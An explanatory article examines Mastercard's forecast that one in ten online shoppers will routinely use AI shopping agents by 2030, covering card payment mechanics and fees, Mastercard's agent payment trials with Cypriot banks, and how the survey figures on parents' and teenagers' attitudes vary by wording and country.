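# Mastercard's forecast of AI agent shopping by 2030 and its trials in Cyprus

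## What is shopping by AI agent, and how does a card payment work?

In a report released in September, Mastercard (2026) forecast that more than one in ten online shoppers could routinely use AI agents to buy things for them by 2030. By the time the report came out, the company had tried out such payments with banks across Europe. *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) lists three in Cyprus: Alpha Bank Cyprus, Bank of Cyprus and Eurobank Limited.

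An AI shopping agent is software, built on an AI model, that can search for, choose and buy products for a person. The payments industry calls the wider business agentic commerce, which also includes agents that work for the seller. Chat assistants have given shopping advice for some time, but making payments is newer. Those payments have to go through a card system whose designers assumed that a person would be at the checkout.

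### From advice to delegated purchase

Take a shopper in Limassol who wants a pair of running shoes for under €100. Software can do more or less of the job:

- The AI advises. The shopper asks which shoes suit a beginner who runs on pavements, reads the answer, then goes to a shop's website and buys a pair in the usual way.
- The AI fills a basket. It finds a shop with the right size in stock at €89 and puts the shoes in the basket. The shopper opens the basket, checks it, and pays.
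- The AI pays after the person approves. It shows the shopper the €89 pair, the shopper clicks "Buy", and the agent goes through the shop's checkout and pays with the shopper's card.
- The AI pays alone, within limits set beforehand. The shopper says "replace my running shoes when they wear out, same size, never more than €100" and some weeks later a parcel arrives.

Advice and basket-filling are assisted shopping, because the person still makes the purchase. A delegated purchase is one that the agent completes, with or without the person's final approval.

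In Mastercard's own running-shoe examples, the agent does not always wait for the customer to click "Buy". In a sales presentation, the customer's request is "Find me running shoes under $100". The assistant searches and explains the trade-offs, and the agent pays only after the customer reviews the options and clicks "Buy". In Mastercard's trend report *Signals* (2025), a customer asks for replacement shoes at under $120, delivered by Friday. The agent checks the fit, compares prices, applies loyalty benefits, pays and issues a receipt, with no click in between. Spending caps and approval requirements limit what it can do, and the customer can withdraw permission at any time. The report also describes "graded permissions", so the same agent might reorder socks without asking but ask before it buys shoes.

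The practical difference is when the person checks the purchase. A shopper who takes advice or approves a purchase can judge a particular pair of shoes, while one who sets limits beforehand has to write a rule that works for shoes they have not seen. "Under €100" leaves open whether delivery counts, whether last year's model will do, and whether a pair at €99 is acceptable when a nearly identical pair costs €60. An agent could respect the limit and still buy the wrong shoes. Mistakes are also more serious when the agent makes the purchase, because the shopper has a charge on the card and a parcel to send back, whereas bad advice wastes only a few minutes.

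This is why a figure for "AI shopping" means little unless it specifies which step of shopping it covers. The same Mastercard sales presentation reports that 38% of consumers in the Asia-Pacific region "now use AI to shop", and that AI agents would handle up to 20% of "eCommerce tasks" in 2025. Asking a chatbot about arch support would count as using AI to shop, and a "task" could be a search, a price comparison or a payment. A shop could truthfully report that half its customers had used AI before buying, even if no agent paid for anything that year.

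Survey questions can also cover opposite ends of the range. In the press release for its forecast, Mastercard reports that 18% of teenagers use AI every week to find the best price, and that 27% say they are likely to use an assistant that chooses and pays by rules they set. The first figure covers assisted shopping that teenagers already do, while the second covers fully delegated purchases they think they might make, so the two should not be read as a rising trend.

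Mastercard's forecast for 2030 is about delegated purchases, in which the agent buys and pays. Its wording doesn't specify whether the person approves each purchase. The forecast counts people, so someone whose agent only reorders coffee every month could count the same as someone whose agent does the whole weekly shop.

### The route of a card payment

Suppose the shopper buys the shoes without any AI, on a shop's website, and that the price is a round €100. Five parties take part: the customer, the shop, the acquirer (the bank or payment firm that accepts card payments for the shop), the card network (here Mastercard) and the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card). The industry speaks of a "four-party" system because it leaves the network itself out of the count. Mastercard (2026) describes the process in its annual report for 2025, and in outline it runs like this:

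1. The customer types in the card details, or picks a saved card, and presses "Pay".
2. The shop sends the details and the amount to its acquirer.
3. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, which routes it to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. EU law also requires two independent proofs of the payer's identity for most online payments, a rule known as strong customer authentication. The issuer then approves or refuses.
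5. The answer goes back along the same path, normally within seconds, and the shop confirms the order.

At this point the issuer has approved the payment, but no money has reached the shop. In clearing, the issuer and acquirer exchange the final details of the transaction through the network. In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer through settlement banks, and the acquirer pays the shop. Mastercard guarantees many of the payments from issuers to acquirers, so an acquirer can still be paid if an issuer fails, but it does not guarantee that an acquirer will pay its shops.

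When the issuer decides whether to approve a purchase, it knows only what is in the payment message and its own records of the customer. An ordinary message carries the amount, the shop and the card, but has no place for what the customer asked for. This matters a good deal when software places the order, though hardly at all when the customer does.

Cards accounted for 40% of European online payments by value in 2022, ahead of digital wallets (29%, some of which draw on a card) and payments straight from a bank account (18%), according to the European Court of Auditors' *Digital payments in the EU* (2025). Visa and Mastercard together hold almost 90% of the market among international card networks. Cyprus is not one of the six EU countries with a national card network, so a card payment there will usually run over an international one, even when the customer and the shop are both in Cyprus.

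### Who earns what on €100

The customer pays €100 and the shop receives a little less. The difference is the merchant service charge, which the shop pays to its acquirer. According to EuroCommerce (2026), the European retailers' lobby, the acquirer passes on the interchange fee to the issuer and the scheme and processing fees to the network, and keeps the rest for its own costs and profit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/751* (2015) caps interchange at 0.2% of the payment for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards. On the €100 shoes, the issuer therefore gets at most 20 cents for a debit card payment and 30 cents for a credit card payment. Member states may set lower caps for domestic payments. The caps do not apply to company cards, or when the issuer or the acquirer is outside the EU.

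Lawmakers capped interchange fees because competition between card networks tends to push them up. Networks compete to have banks issue their cards, and a bank prefers the card that earns it more interchange. Shops then pass the cost on in their prices. The lawmakers based the caps on the merchant indifference test, which estimates the fee a shop would willingly pay when it compares the cost of taking a card with the cost of taking cash.

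From the regulation's wording, the caps seem to apply to an AI agent's purchases too. Its definition of a card payment includes one made by "software", and its definition of a payment transaction includes one initiated on the payer's behalf. A bank in Cyprus would therefore earn no more interchange on a pair of shoes if an agent bought them than if the customer did. It would gain only if its customers bought more or moved spending onto its cards from elsewhere.

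Mastercard, like Visa, earns scheme and processing fees from the acquirer for handling each payment (PSR, 2025). Some of the services the acquirer pays for are compulsory, according to PSR, the British payments regulator. The fees depend on the value and number of payments, according to a Mastercard filing reproduced by edgar.tools. Mastercard does not issue cards, lend money or take a share of the interest that cardholders pay. It administers the interchange fee, and it or the banks set the default rates, but the issuer receives the money.

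The network's share on one pair of shoes is hard to calculate because there are many fees and they vary. *EU Court of Auditors criticizes hidden surcharges for credit card payments*, published by heise online, reports the auditors' estimates for the whole EU: €2 to €3 billion a year in interchange and around €1 billion in scheme fees, which go to the networks. Scheme fees would then be a third to a half of interchange. If that ratio held for the shoes, and the issuer received the full capped amount, the network would get roughly 7 to 15 cents, though this is an average and actual fees would differ.

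Payment fees are only part of Mastercard's business. For April to June 2026 it reported net revenue of $9,277 million, of which $5,451 million came from the payment network and $3,826 million from "value-added services and solutions", such as fraud prevention, data analysis and consulting. Revenue from services grew by 20% in a year and revenue from the network by 10%. Agents that pay by card could increase both kinds of revenue, because each purchase brings a fee and banks and shops that worry about agents are likely to buy security products. Mastercard's forecast for 2030 may still be right, but the company has a direct commercial interest in it coming true.

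### Tokens and passkeys

An ordinary online payment is vulnerable because the card number is the same at every shop, so a thief who copies it from one shop's database can try it at thousands of others. A token is a substitute number that works only under set conditions. If the Limassol shopper saves a card with the shoe shop, the shop can store a token that works only for payments to that shop. The card network keeps a record of which card the token stands for and swaps in the real number when a payment comes through. A thief who steals the token can't use it at any other shop, and the bank can cancel it without replacing the customer's card.

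About 40% of all Mastercard transactions used tokens in 2025, according to the company's annual report. For online payments in Europe, Mastercard (2026) puts the share at three in five and the target at 100% by 2030. Tokens are useful for AI agents because a token can be tied to one agent, just as it can be tied to one shop. The agent never holds the card number, and the customer can cut it off without affecting anything else.

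A passkey, by contrast, is used to prove that the right person is there. It is a login key stored on the customer's phone or computer, which the customer unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device then uses the key to sign a request from the bank or network, which can check the signature without receiving the key. Because the customer doesn't type a password, a fake website can't collect one. Van de Walle reports that the banks in Mastercard's European tests, including the Cypriot ones, used passkeys to authenticate the payments.

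Together, the token and passkey establish which card is paying, under what conditions, and whether someone able to unlock the customer's device consented, but not whether the shoes are the ones the customer wanted. Using a passkey also requires a fingerprint or face scan at a particular moment, which is easy to arrange when the customer approves each purchase. When the agent pays alone weeks later, the consent has to come from the day the customer set the limits, and the bank needs some way to connect that consent to the payment.

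### Why automated buyers look like fraud

For most of the history of online shopping, shops had good reason to be suspicious of a program at the checkout. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers use scripts to find out which ones still work, often by making many small purchases in quick succession. Resellers use bots to buy up concert tickets or limited-edition trainers before human customers can. Shops learned to look for warning signs, such as a form filled in faster than anyone can type, a connection from a data centre instead of a home, or a device the customer has never used before. Issuers and networks also check the payment itself for signs of fraud. Mastercard's network, for example, can give a payment a fraud score in real time.

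An AI agent that buys shoes for its owner can leave many of the same traces as a card-testing script. It may run on a server in another country, fill in the address instantly and pay from a device the bank has never seen. If the shop blocks the agent, it loses a sale to an honest customer, but relaxing its filters to let agents in may also let in card-testing scripts.

The industry's answer is to make honest agents recognisable. Westpac NZ (2026), a New Zealand bank that has worked with Mastercard on agent payments, argues that issuers, acquirers and shops need to know when an agent is behind a purchase to apply controls, settle disputes and detect fraud. Mastercard tells shops that agents are already completing purchases while shops are left "without insight, authentication, agent-ready flows or control". Mastercard is promoting its own system, which admits only registered agents, but the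 problem it describes is real, because a checkout that can only test whether the buyer is human cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's script.

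## What does the Mastercard report predict, and on what basis?

Mastercard published *A short history of the future of shopping and payments* on 8 September 2026. The report covers how agents could move shopping "from doing to delegating", what that would mean for retailers and their customers, and how payment systems would have to change before people can safely let software spend their money. Each chapter includes Mastercard's advice to cardholders, retailers and banks, so the report is both a forecast and a guide for the company's customers.

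Mastercard developed the 15 predictions with four futurists, people who write and lecture about the future. The lead contributor, Magnus Lindkvist, is a Swede who has worked in the field for almost two decades, according to *Futurolog*, an article on the Slovenian news site Žurnal24 about a talk he gave at a Mastercard event in Ljubljana in October. He co-wrote *How to make AI useful*. The other three are Patrick Dixon, who wrote *How AI will change your life*, Katja Forbes, who wrote *Machine customers: The evolution has begun*, and Theodora Lau, who wrote *Banking on (artificial) intelligence*. All four know the subject but, judging by their books' titles, none is a sceptic.

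### The central forecast and its wordings

The main prediction is that more than one in ten online shoppers, or over 300 million people, could routinely use AI agents to shop and pay by 2030. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, also cites the report's estimate that "AI-driven consumer spending" could reach £370 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade.

Mastercard words its prediction about shoppers in three ways in the same press release. In the headline, one in ten "people" "will" routinely use agents. In the opening sentence, "more than one in ten online shoppers" "are expected to" do so, and in the closing notes, 300 million online shoppers "could".

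Journalists used different versions of the forecast's wording. Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*, an account of a Mastercard event in London, and Payment Expert's *Why agentic AI could change card issuers’ loyalty battle* both use "will". Δούνης (2026), in *Έκθεση Mastercard* on the Greek business site Sofokleousin, uses "will" in the headline and a softer verb in the text. Glas Slavonije's Croatian article, *UI bi do kraja desetljeća mogao pregovarati o cijenama i obavljati kupnje* (2026), keeps "could".

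| Where | Who | Verb | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard, headline | one in 10 people | will | routinely |
| Mastercard, opening | more than one in ten online shoppers | are expected to | routinely |
| Mastercard, notes | more than 300 million online shoppers | could | routinely |
| The Paypers | one in ten online shoppers | will | routinely |
| Business Leader | one in 10 consumers | will | not stated |
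| Payment Expert | one in 10 consumers | will | not stated |
| Δούνης, text | more than one in ten consumers | are estimated to | systematically |
| Glas Slavonije | more than 300 million online shoppers | could | regularly |

Changing "online shoppers" to "people" raises the number to more than 800 million, a tenth of everyone alive and well over twice Mastercard's figure. "Consumers" is vaguer, but it includes people who have never ordered online. Leaving out "routinely" makes the prediction much easier to fulfil, because someone who let an agent buy something once would count.

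Whether the forecast could be proved wrong depends on its verb. If 40 million people were using agents this way in 2030, a forecast using "will" would be wrong, but one using "could" would still be true. "Are expected to" suggests that the outcome is more likely than not, without giving a probability. "Could" is probably the fairest reading, since Mastercard uses it in the notes, where it lists its predictions individually.

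### What the number rests on

Mastercard credits the forecast to "futurists' predictions" in the opening sentence of its release. The release contains no model, no count of the people who already shop this way, no probability and no definition of "routinely". Mastercard's web page for the report and the articles that quote the report also lack these. The full report may contain a calculation that Mastercard left out of its publicity, but Mastercard would have had reason to publicize it.

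Alongside the forecast, Mastercard published a survey in which the polling firm Opinium asked parents and teenagers in 13 countries about their present habits and attitudes. Their answers alone could not produce a worldwide count of shoppers in 2030, although Glas Slavonije may suggest that they did by attributing the 300 million to Mastercard "research".

Payment Expert cites a more relevant finding from the report, that roughly one in five UK adults would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. If online shoppers everywhere were equally likely to use it, half of those people would have to become regular users to reach one in ten. That could happen in four years. However, people often say in polls that they would probably use something and then don't, and Britain is one of the countries where Mastercard expects agents to catch on early.

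The forecast is hard to judge because it gives no starting figure. If one million people routinely bought through agents at the end of 2026, that number would have to more than quadruple every year to reach 300 million by the end of 2030. If 30 million already did, it would have to grow by about 80% a year. "By 2030" could also mean by the first day of that year, which leaves three years instead of four. Starting from one million, the number of users would then have to increase almost sevenfold each year.

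Lindkvist offers an argument about chores instead of a model. People enjoy some shopping, he argues, but they buy groceries, car insurance and printer ink because they have to, and would gladly let someone else do it. "Agentic AI does for shopping what the washing machine did for laundry," he told the London audience. This is a good reason to think that demand exists, and it suggests which purchases people would hand over first. But it doesn't show how many people would use agents or by when, since the same argument would fit one shopper in fifty or one in three, in 2030 or 2035. The comparison also leaves out the hard part of the agent's job, which is choosing what to buy and paying for it.

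In the report's conclusion, which Payment Expert quotes, Lindkvist expects agents to follow the same path as aeroplanes. He says the people who believed that nobody would ever fly doubted that aeroplanes were useful once they had seen one, and eventually took flying for granted. But he chose an invention that succeeded, so the example can't show how often doubted inventions succeed. It also gives little support for the 2030 date, because the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and most people had to wait decades before they could board an airliner.

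Lindkvist sees only "a mild interest" among the companies he works with, Business Leader reports, because most of them use AI as a fast research tool. He thinks that interest could grow exponentially. In late October, Mastercard's head of product called the sudden emergence of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point", Roberts reported in *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026). If agents like these spread quickly, the forecast made in early September could turn out too low.

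### What the sums imply

If 300 million people are one in ten online shoppers, there would be about three billion online shoppers in 2030, somewhat more than a third of the world's population. The total could be smaller, since Mastercard writes "more than" before both figures. If the share were 12%, for example, 300 million people would imply 2.5 billion online shoppers.

Dividing £370 billion by 300 million gives about £1,230 per person per year. If "routinely" means once a week, the average purchase would be about £24, and if it means once a month, about £100. In Britain or Cyprus, £24 a week would not pay for a family's whole weekly shop, but it would cover coffee, detergent, pet food and a streaming subscription or two. Or the year's total could cover one car insurance renewal and a couple of flights, with little left over.

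Users' spending could differ widely from the average. If half of them gave their agents only £300 a year to spend on subscriptions, the other half would each have to give theirs nearly £2,200 to keep the total at £370 billion.

Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK embraces £29 billion AI shopping assistant opportunity* cites a forecast of £416.75 billion for British e-commerce alone by the end of the decade, which is more than Mastercard's figure for AI-driven spending worldwide. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so the British forecast works out at about £7,500 each, and £1,230 would be about a sixth of that. Mastercard is therefore describing people who delegate a modest part of their online shopping, at least in rich countries. The consultancy McKinsey projects $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030, some six to ten times Mastercard's total, according to PPC Land's *AI shopping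 adoption accelerates ahead of holiday season as trust emerges* (2025).

These calculations assume that the 300 million people account for all of the £370 billion, which may not be true. The Paypers describes the money as "AI-driven" spending, which could include running shoes that a chatbot recommended but a person paid for. If it does, delegated purchases make up only part of the £370 billion, and the amount per agent user is lower than £1,230. People who use an agent once or twice a year would also add to the spending without counting as routine users. Mastercard's press release for the Baltic states gives the 300 million but not the £370 billion, so it doesn't show how the two figures relate.

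Mastercard's executives expect people to assist their agents for a while before fully autonomous spending becomes common, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce*. Many of the 300 million might therefore still be approving each purchase in 2030. That would be a smaller change in behaviour than the headline suggests. It is perhaps also more believable, since Sataua wrote in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) that shoppers are still reluctant to let agents spend their money.

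### First purchases and first countries

Mastercard expects people to delegate everyday purchases first, such as groceries, medicines and subscriptions. In the notes to the release, it refers to "recurring and lower-risk purchases". Purchases of this kind fit well with the figure of £24 a week.

However, medicines are hard to describe as lower-risk. An agent that orders the wrong shampoo wastes a few pounds, but the wrong dose, or a remedy that reacts badly with another medicine, can harm the person taking it. The British coverage doesn't mention medicines. Business Leader lists groceries, toiletries and subscriptions, and The Paypers lists only groceries and subscriptions.

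Subscriptions already renew automatically, so an agent is useful only if it compares offers, switches provider or cancels. Žurnal24 lists cancelling subscriptions among the chores that AI could take over. If a company counted every automatic renewal that passes through an AI assistant as a purchase by an agent, the number of "routine" users could grow very quickly without much change in how people shop, so a definition of "routinely" would need to prevent this.

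Mastercard expects the UK, China, the United States and South Korea to be the first countries to adopt agent shopping at scale, according to The Paypers. Of these, only the UK was among the 13 countries in the survey of parents and teenagers, so the survey can't support the choice of the other three. One in ten is a worldwide figure, so if some countries are well above it, others must be below it. Neither the release nor the coverage gives a figure for Cyprus or justifies applying one in ten to Cypriot shoppers.

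### The other predictions

Mastercard prints five of the 15 predictions in the notes to the release. Two of them are the 300 million users and the delegation of routine purchases. The others are that retailers will need to serve agents as well as people, that trust will determine adoption, and that payments will require new ways to identify and authorise the buyer. The rest of the release, Mastercard's web page and the press coverage contain more forecasts from the report and its contributors:

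- Agents negotiate for shoppers on a large scale, so the price on the shelf becomes the shop's opening offer.
- Smart watches and rings show how a product is performing after the sale.
- "Physical AI agents", presumably robots, walk into shops for the first time.
- Agents choose the card or other payment method for each purchase by comparing costs and benefits.
- At least three financial regulators from the G20 group of large economies issue formal guidance on AI agents.
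- Payments by agents carry a machine-readable statement of who is liable if something goes wrong.
- Proof of what the customer authorised becomes as valuable as the payment itself.
- A website that takes more than three seconds to load risks losing 80% or more of its sales (Dixon).
- A company's biggest customer is a network of agents that negotiates with itself (Forbes).

Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. Anyone will be able to count the regulators that have issued guidance by 2030, so that prediction could clearly turn out wrong. "Trust will determine adoption" fits any result, because trust can be used to explain both high and low adoption. Dixon's prediction includes two precise numbers, but its wording is "risks losing", so a slow website that kept its customers would not disprove it.

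The prediction is also stronger in the English release than in the Greek article by Δούνης. In the release, Lindkvist predicts that by 2030 buying and shopping "will no longer mean the same thing", while the article says they will "not necessarily" be the same thing, which is hard to dispute even today.

At the London event, Lindkvist also made a prediction that the one-in-ten figure doesn't cover. He argued that trade between businesses has more to gain from agents than retail does, because prices are often negotiable and firms spend a lot of time requesting offers and haggling over discounts. Agents could do this for both sides, for as long as needed. He answered the objection that this sounds risky by saying that a firm can cap an agent's spending or require a sign-off, whereas it might check a human manager's budget only once a quarter. If he is right, agents could become important to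 Mastercard's business even if consumers are slow to use them.

### Mastercard's stake in the forecast

On 9 September, the day after the report came out, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Connect and an expanded version of Agent Suite for Merchants, products that help shops build their own shopping agents and make their goods visible to other companies' agents. The Paypers reports that Mastercard had also just opened a UK test environment where retailers can try out agent payments and disputes before they go live. According to Mastercard's *Helping the UK get AI ready*, the company is also preparing a "Virtual CFO", an AI finance adviser for small firms, which it expects to introduce in Britain in 2027. Mastercard therefore sells much of what shops and banks would need to follow the report's advice to get ready for agents.

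The company also expects agents to bring it more payments because, as Crowdfund Insider explains, an agent looking for the best price and availability may split an order between several shops. A person buying €100 worth of household goods might get them all from one shop to save time, while an agent could order from three. The customer would spend no more, but Mastercard would handle and charge for three payments instead of one.

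The direct gain from fees looks modest, though. If Mastercard kept between 7 and 15 cents of every €100, the rough range for Europe, £370 billion of spending would bring in about £260 million to £555 million a year. Mastercard's revenue is around $9.3 billion a quarter, so even the higher sum would add only about 2%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all the spending goes through Mastercard, although Visa and others would carry much of it, and Chinese shoppers mostly pay with domestic apps. It also treats all the spending as new, when a good part of it would be groceries and subscriptions that people already pay for by card. Higher fees outside Europe could raise the total, but probably not enough to make the gain large.

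Mastercard probably has more to gain from selling security and data services for agent payments, and more to lose if agents pay in some other way. Lau predicts that agents will compare payment methods for each purchase. An agent might then choose a rival's card or a bank transfer for a customer who has used the same Mastercard card out of habit for ten years. Sataua describes payment companies racing to shape AI shopping while it is still new, and a widely quoted forecast helps Mastercard persuade banks and shops to adopt its system early. Mastercard calls the spread of agents "the next major evolution of commerce" in its publicity.

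None of this makes the forecast false. Whether 300 million people use agents in 2030 depends on what the agents can do, what shops accept and what customers want, and Mastercard's motives for publishing a number don't affect most of these. The company can even help bring the result about by investing in it. Lindkvist also describes agents that would reduce card spending, which does not fit well with Mastercard's interests. In the report, he imagines one that makes its owner wait a day before an impulse purchase, and in Ljubljana he described another that advises against a €300 city break.

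Mastercard's commercial stake matters because readers can't check the calculation behind the forecast. They have to trust the judgement of four futurists whom Mastercard selected, and a company with products to sell has little reason to publicise a low number. Mastercard could help by publishing figures on current use. Its system registers agents and gives them their own tokens, so the company can presumably count the payments they make and the customers who use them. In the release it mentions Europe's first live agent payment, but gives no total.

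## What did the survey of parents and teenagers find?

For the survey that Mastercard published with its forecast, Opinium questioned 13,000 pairs of parents and children aged 13 to 18, or 26,000 people in all, in June and July 2026. According to Mastercard, they lived in Bulgaria, Czechia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The list does not include Cyprus or Greece.

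An even split would give 1,000 pairs per country, which fits the 2,000 British respondents that The Paypers reports. Equal samples are useful for comparing countries, but in a simple average of all 13, Bulgaria would count as much as Germany, which has more than ten times as many people. Mastercard does not mention any weighting to correct for this in its notes on method.

The survey questioned parents and teenagers in pairs. Each parent and child usually share a home, an income and an internet connection, so if the teenagers use AI more than their parents do, differences in family income or internet access can't be the reason. The survey is therefore better for comparing generations than for estimating how many people will use AI shopping agents.

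### The main results

Opinium asked both groups about a "fully AI-run shopping assistant", which recommends products, chooses between them and completes purchases following rules the user has set. The other questions were about advice, trust and expectations. A dash means Mastercard's release has no figure for that group.

| | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to use a fully AI-run shopping assistant | 27% | 16% |
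| Use AI every week to find the best price or discount | 18% | 10% |
| Would trust an AI's product recommendation over a friend's | 31% | – |
| Would trust AI over their parents' advice | 23% | – |
| Expect AI shopping to define the child's generation | – | 67% |
| Expect AI shopping to define their own generation | – | 5% |

On both questions that Opinium asked both groups, the teenagers' figures were nearly twice their parents'. Still, nearly three-quarters of the teenagers did not say they were likely to use the assistant, and more than four in five don't use AI to look for bargains every week.

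Parents and teenagers seem readier to predict that AI will change other people's shopping than their own. Two-thirds of parents think AI shopping will define their child's generation. Hardly any think it will define their own, although 16% say they would probably use the assistant themselves. Among teenagers, 62% believe AI will significantly change how their generation shops, more than twice the share who say they are likely to hand over their own shopping.

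Mastercard also reports that 14% of parents aged 18 to 34 use AI weekly to research products, compared with 10% of those over 55. The difference is only four points, and the younger parents may not be typical of their age group. Every parent in the survey has a child of at least 13, so a 34-year-old parent had that child by 21, unless they are a step-parent or guardian.

### Differences between countries

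British families were keener than average. The Paypers reports that 36% of teenagers and 24% of parents in the UK said they were likely to use the fully AI-run assistant, and that 27% of the teenagers would trust AI over their parents' advice. It also reports that 62% of young Britons expect AI to change how their generation shops, but this may not be a separate British result, because the figure for all 13 countries is the same.

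In Poland, 30% of teenagers and 18% of parents said they would use such an assistant, according to *30 proc. nastolatków pozwoliłoby AI sfinalizować zakupy w internecie* (2026), an article on the marketing site Interaktywnie.com. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Polish teenagers may not differ from the average of 27%, but British teenagers probably do.

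The Czech figures are higher still. Dolejš writes in *Polovina českých teenagerů chce nakupovat s pomocí umělé inteligence* that almost half of Czech teenagers intend to entrust purchases to an AI agent and a third of parents plan to try AI shopping. Czech families may be unusually enthusiastic, or they may have been asked a question that was easier to say yes to. The article doesn't include the question, and planning to "try" AI shopping is a weaker commitment than being "likely to use" it.

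The results vary too much between countries to pick a good figure for Cyprus. An estimate for Cypriot teenagers based on the British results would be a third higher than one based on the average.

### Do teenagers trust AI over friends and parents?

In the survey, 31% of teenagers would trust an AI's recommendation over a friend's, and 23% would trust AI over their parents. These results don't support Mastercard's claim, in the subheading of its release, that "the next generation of shoppers already trust AI over friends and parents". At most 23% of teenagers would trust AI over both, and the share may be far lower.

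Some of the other 69% may trust AI and their friends equally, or have no opinion, rather than trust their friends more. The question was also only about product recommendations. A teenager might agree because they were thinking of laptops, which their friends know little about, and still ask those friends which trainers to buy.

Journalists repeated the claim with varying care. The headline of Walk-Morris (2026), *Teens start to trust AI recommendations more than friends, parents*, softens it with "start to", and the photo caption refers to a fourth of teenagers. The Globes headline, *Third of young Israelis trust AI more than their parents* (2026), is true only of 17- and 18-year-olds, 32% of whom prefer AI's recommendations to their parents'. Among all Israeli teenagers, the share is a quarter. The head of Mastercard Israel nevertheless told Globes that teenagers there "already rely on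 AI recommendations more than on their parents".

Across the 13 countries, teenagers are more willing to put AI above a friend than above a parent. In Israel the order is reversed, and only 19% of teenagers rely on AI more than on their friends. Globes takes this as a sign of how strong peer groups are. The reversal also suggests that teenagers' trust in AI depends on whom they are comparing it with.

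The consultancy PSE Consulting commissioned a separate survey of 4,250 people in Britain, the United States, France and Germany who already shop online with AI. Even among these shoppers, only 14% said they simply follow the AI's top recommendation, while 32% decide mainly on price, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *PSE Consulting flags how AI is reshaping online shopping behaviour*.

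### With or without a final click

In the Polish results, only 6% of parents would let AI make a purchase without their final confirmation, while 61% would never allow it and 33% said it would depend on the amount. Mastercard's international release has no figures on this question. The Polish parents' main worries were losing control over what the AI buys (43%) and fraud or hacking (41%).

This may be compatible with the 18% of Polish parents who would use an assistant that completes purchases by rules, because a price limit is a rule. A parent who would let software spend 50 złoty but not 500 could belong to both the 18% and the 33%. Others may have assumed they would still press a final "Buy" button, which the question didn't mention. The share of Polish parents open to letting AI buy for them is 6%, 18% or 39%, depending on the answer quoted. The 39% includes everyone who would allow it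 for at least some amounts.

Most Israeli adults also want to give final approval, Globes reports. When asked what agents might buy, parents most often chose holidays (52%), followed by home and cleaning products (51%) and food and drink (46%). Holidays are among the most expensive things a family buys, so parents more likely imagined an agent that plans a trip and then asks for approval than one that books without asking. Israeli teenagers most often chose fashion and footwear (60.5%). Neither group put groceries first, although Mastercard expects groceries to be among the first things people delegate.

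### Why other surveys give different answers

Mastercard has also published much higher figures. In June, Nili Klenoff, an executive in its advertising business, cited a Mastercard survey in which 33% of consumers would trust an AI agent to spend up to $1,000 without prior approval. Beet.TV's *Mastercard’s Nili Klenoff* does not give the survey's countries, sample size or question wording. Payment Expert also mentions no sample for the finding in Mastercard's September report that about one in five UK adults would be likely to use autonomous AI.

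An earlier Mastercard survey is better documented. Levitsky, who works in Mastercard's communications team, writes that The Harris Poll questioned more than 4,000 consumers in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates about the 2025 holiday season. The trade publication CX Dive reports that half of the younger adults would let AI buy all their gifts "if it meant avoiding holiday stress".

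When other companies asked people about approval, the answers were closer to those of the Polish parents. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain, and Sataua reports that more than half were uncomfortable letting AI buy for them. According to *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026), the consultancy Accenture found that one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval.

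| Source | Who answered | What they would do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaktywnie.com | Polish parents | let AI buy without their final confirmation | 6% (33% more, depending on the amount) |
| Sataua | US and UK fashion shoppers | let AI buy without approval under conditions set beforehand | 7% |
| Hale | consumers | trust an agent to complete transactions without approval | about 10% |
| Mastercard | parents in 13 countries | probably use an assistant that buys by their rules | 16% |
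| Payment Expert | UK adults | probably use AI that acts autonomously within their goals | about 20% |
| Mastercard | teenagers in 13 countries | probably use an assistant that buys by their rules | 27% |
| Beet.TV | consumers | trust an agent with up to $1,000 without prior approval | 33% |
| CX Dive | Gen Z and millennials in four countries | let AI buy all their gifts if it spared them holiday stress | 50% |

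Wording probably explains a good part of the range from 6% to 50%, but it can't explain all of it, because different people answered these questions. The holiday question mentions a benefit, less stress, but no risk. The questions about rules and goals put the user in charge and don't mention the missing click. When a question mentions approval, the share is 10% or less, with one exception.

The exception is the $1,000 question, which is about trust and sets a limit. People can say they would trust an agent without committing to anything, and someone who would trust one with a $20 grocery order might agree to "up to $1,000" without imagining that it would ever spend so much. In its headline, Beet.TV drops the limit and reports that a third of consumers would let an agent "spend $1,000", which sounds much bolder. A stated limit may also reassure people who would refuse an open-ended permission.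 If 39% of Polish parents would accept unapproved purchases of some size, then 33% for a question with a limit is not so surprising, although $1,000 is a high limit.

In Accenture's report, 74% of respondents said they trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase without their approval. The 74% is more than twice Opinium's figure for teenagers and their friends, so similar-sounding questions can produce very different results.

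The figure for UK adults, roughly 20%, is close to Opinium's 24% of British parents who would probably use the fully AI-run assistant, and the wording is similar. ACI's 7% may be low for shopping in general, because many people enjoy choosing clothes. An ACI product director told Sataua, "We want to be the ones to make that final click," but fewer people would say that about household basics such as dishwasher tablets.

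### Who the survey leaves out

The only adults in Opinium's sample are parents of teenagers. This excludes nearly everyone in their twenties, who have their own money and tend to adopt new technology quickly. In a survey that Opinium did for American Express, 37% of people aged 18 to 34 said they planned to or would use AI tools when shopping online, compared with 29% of all respondents. The sample also leaves out most pensioners, who are probably less keen than the average parent. These two omissions have opposite effects, so the share of all adults who would use such an assistant could be above or below 16%.

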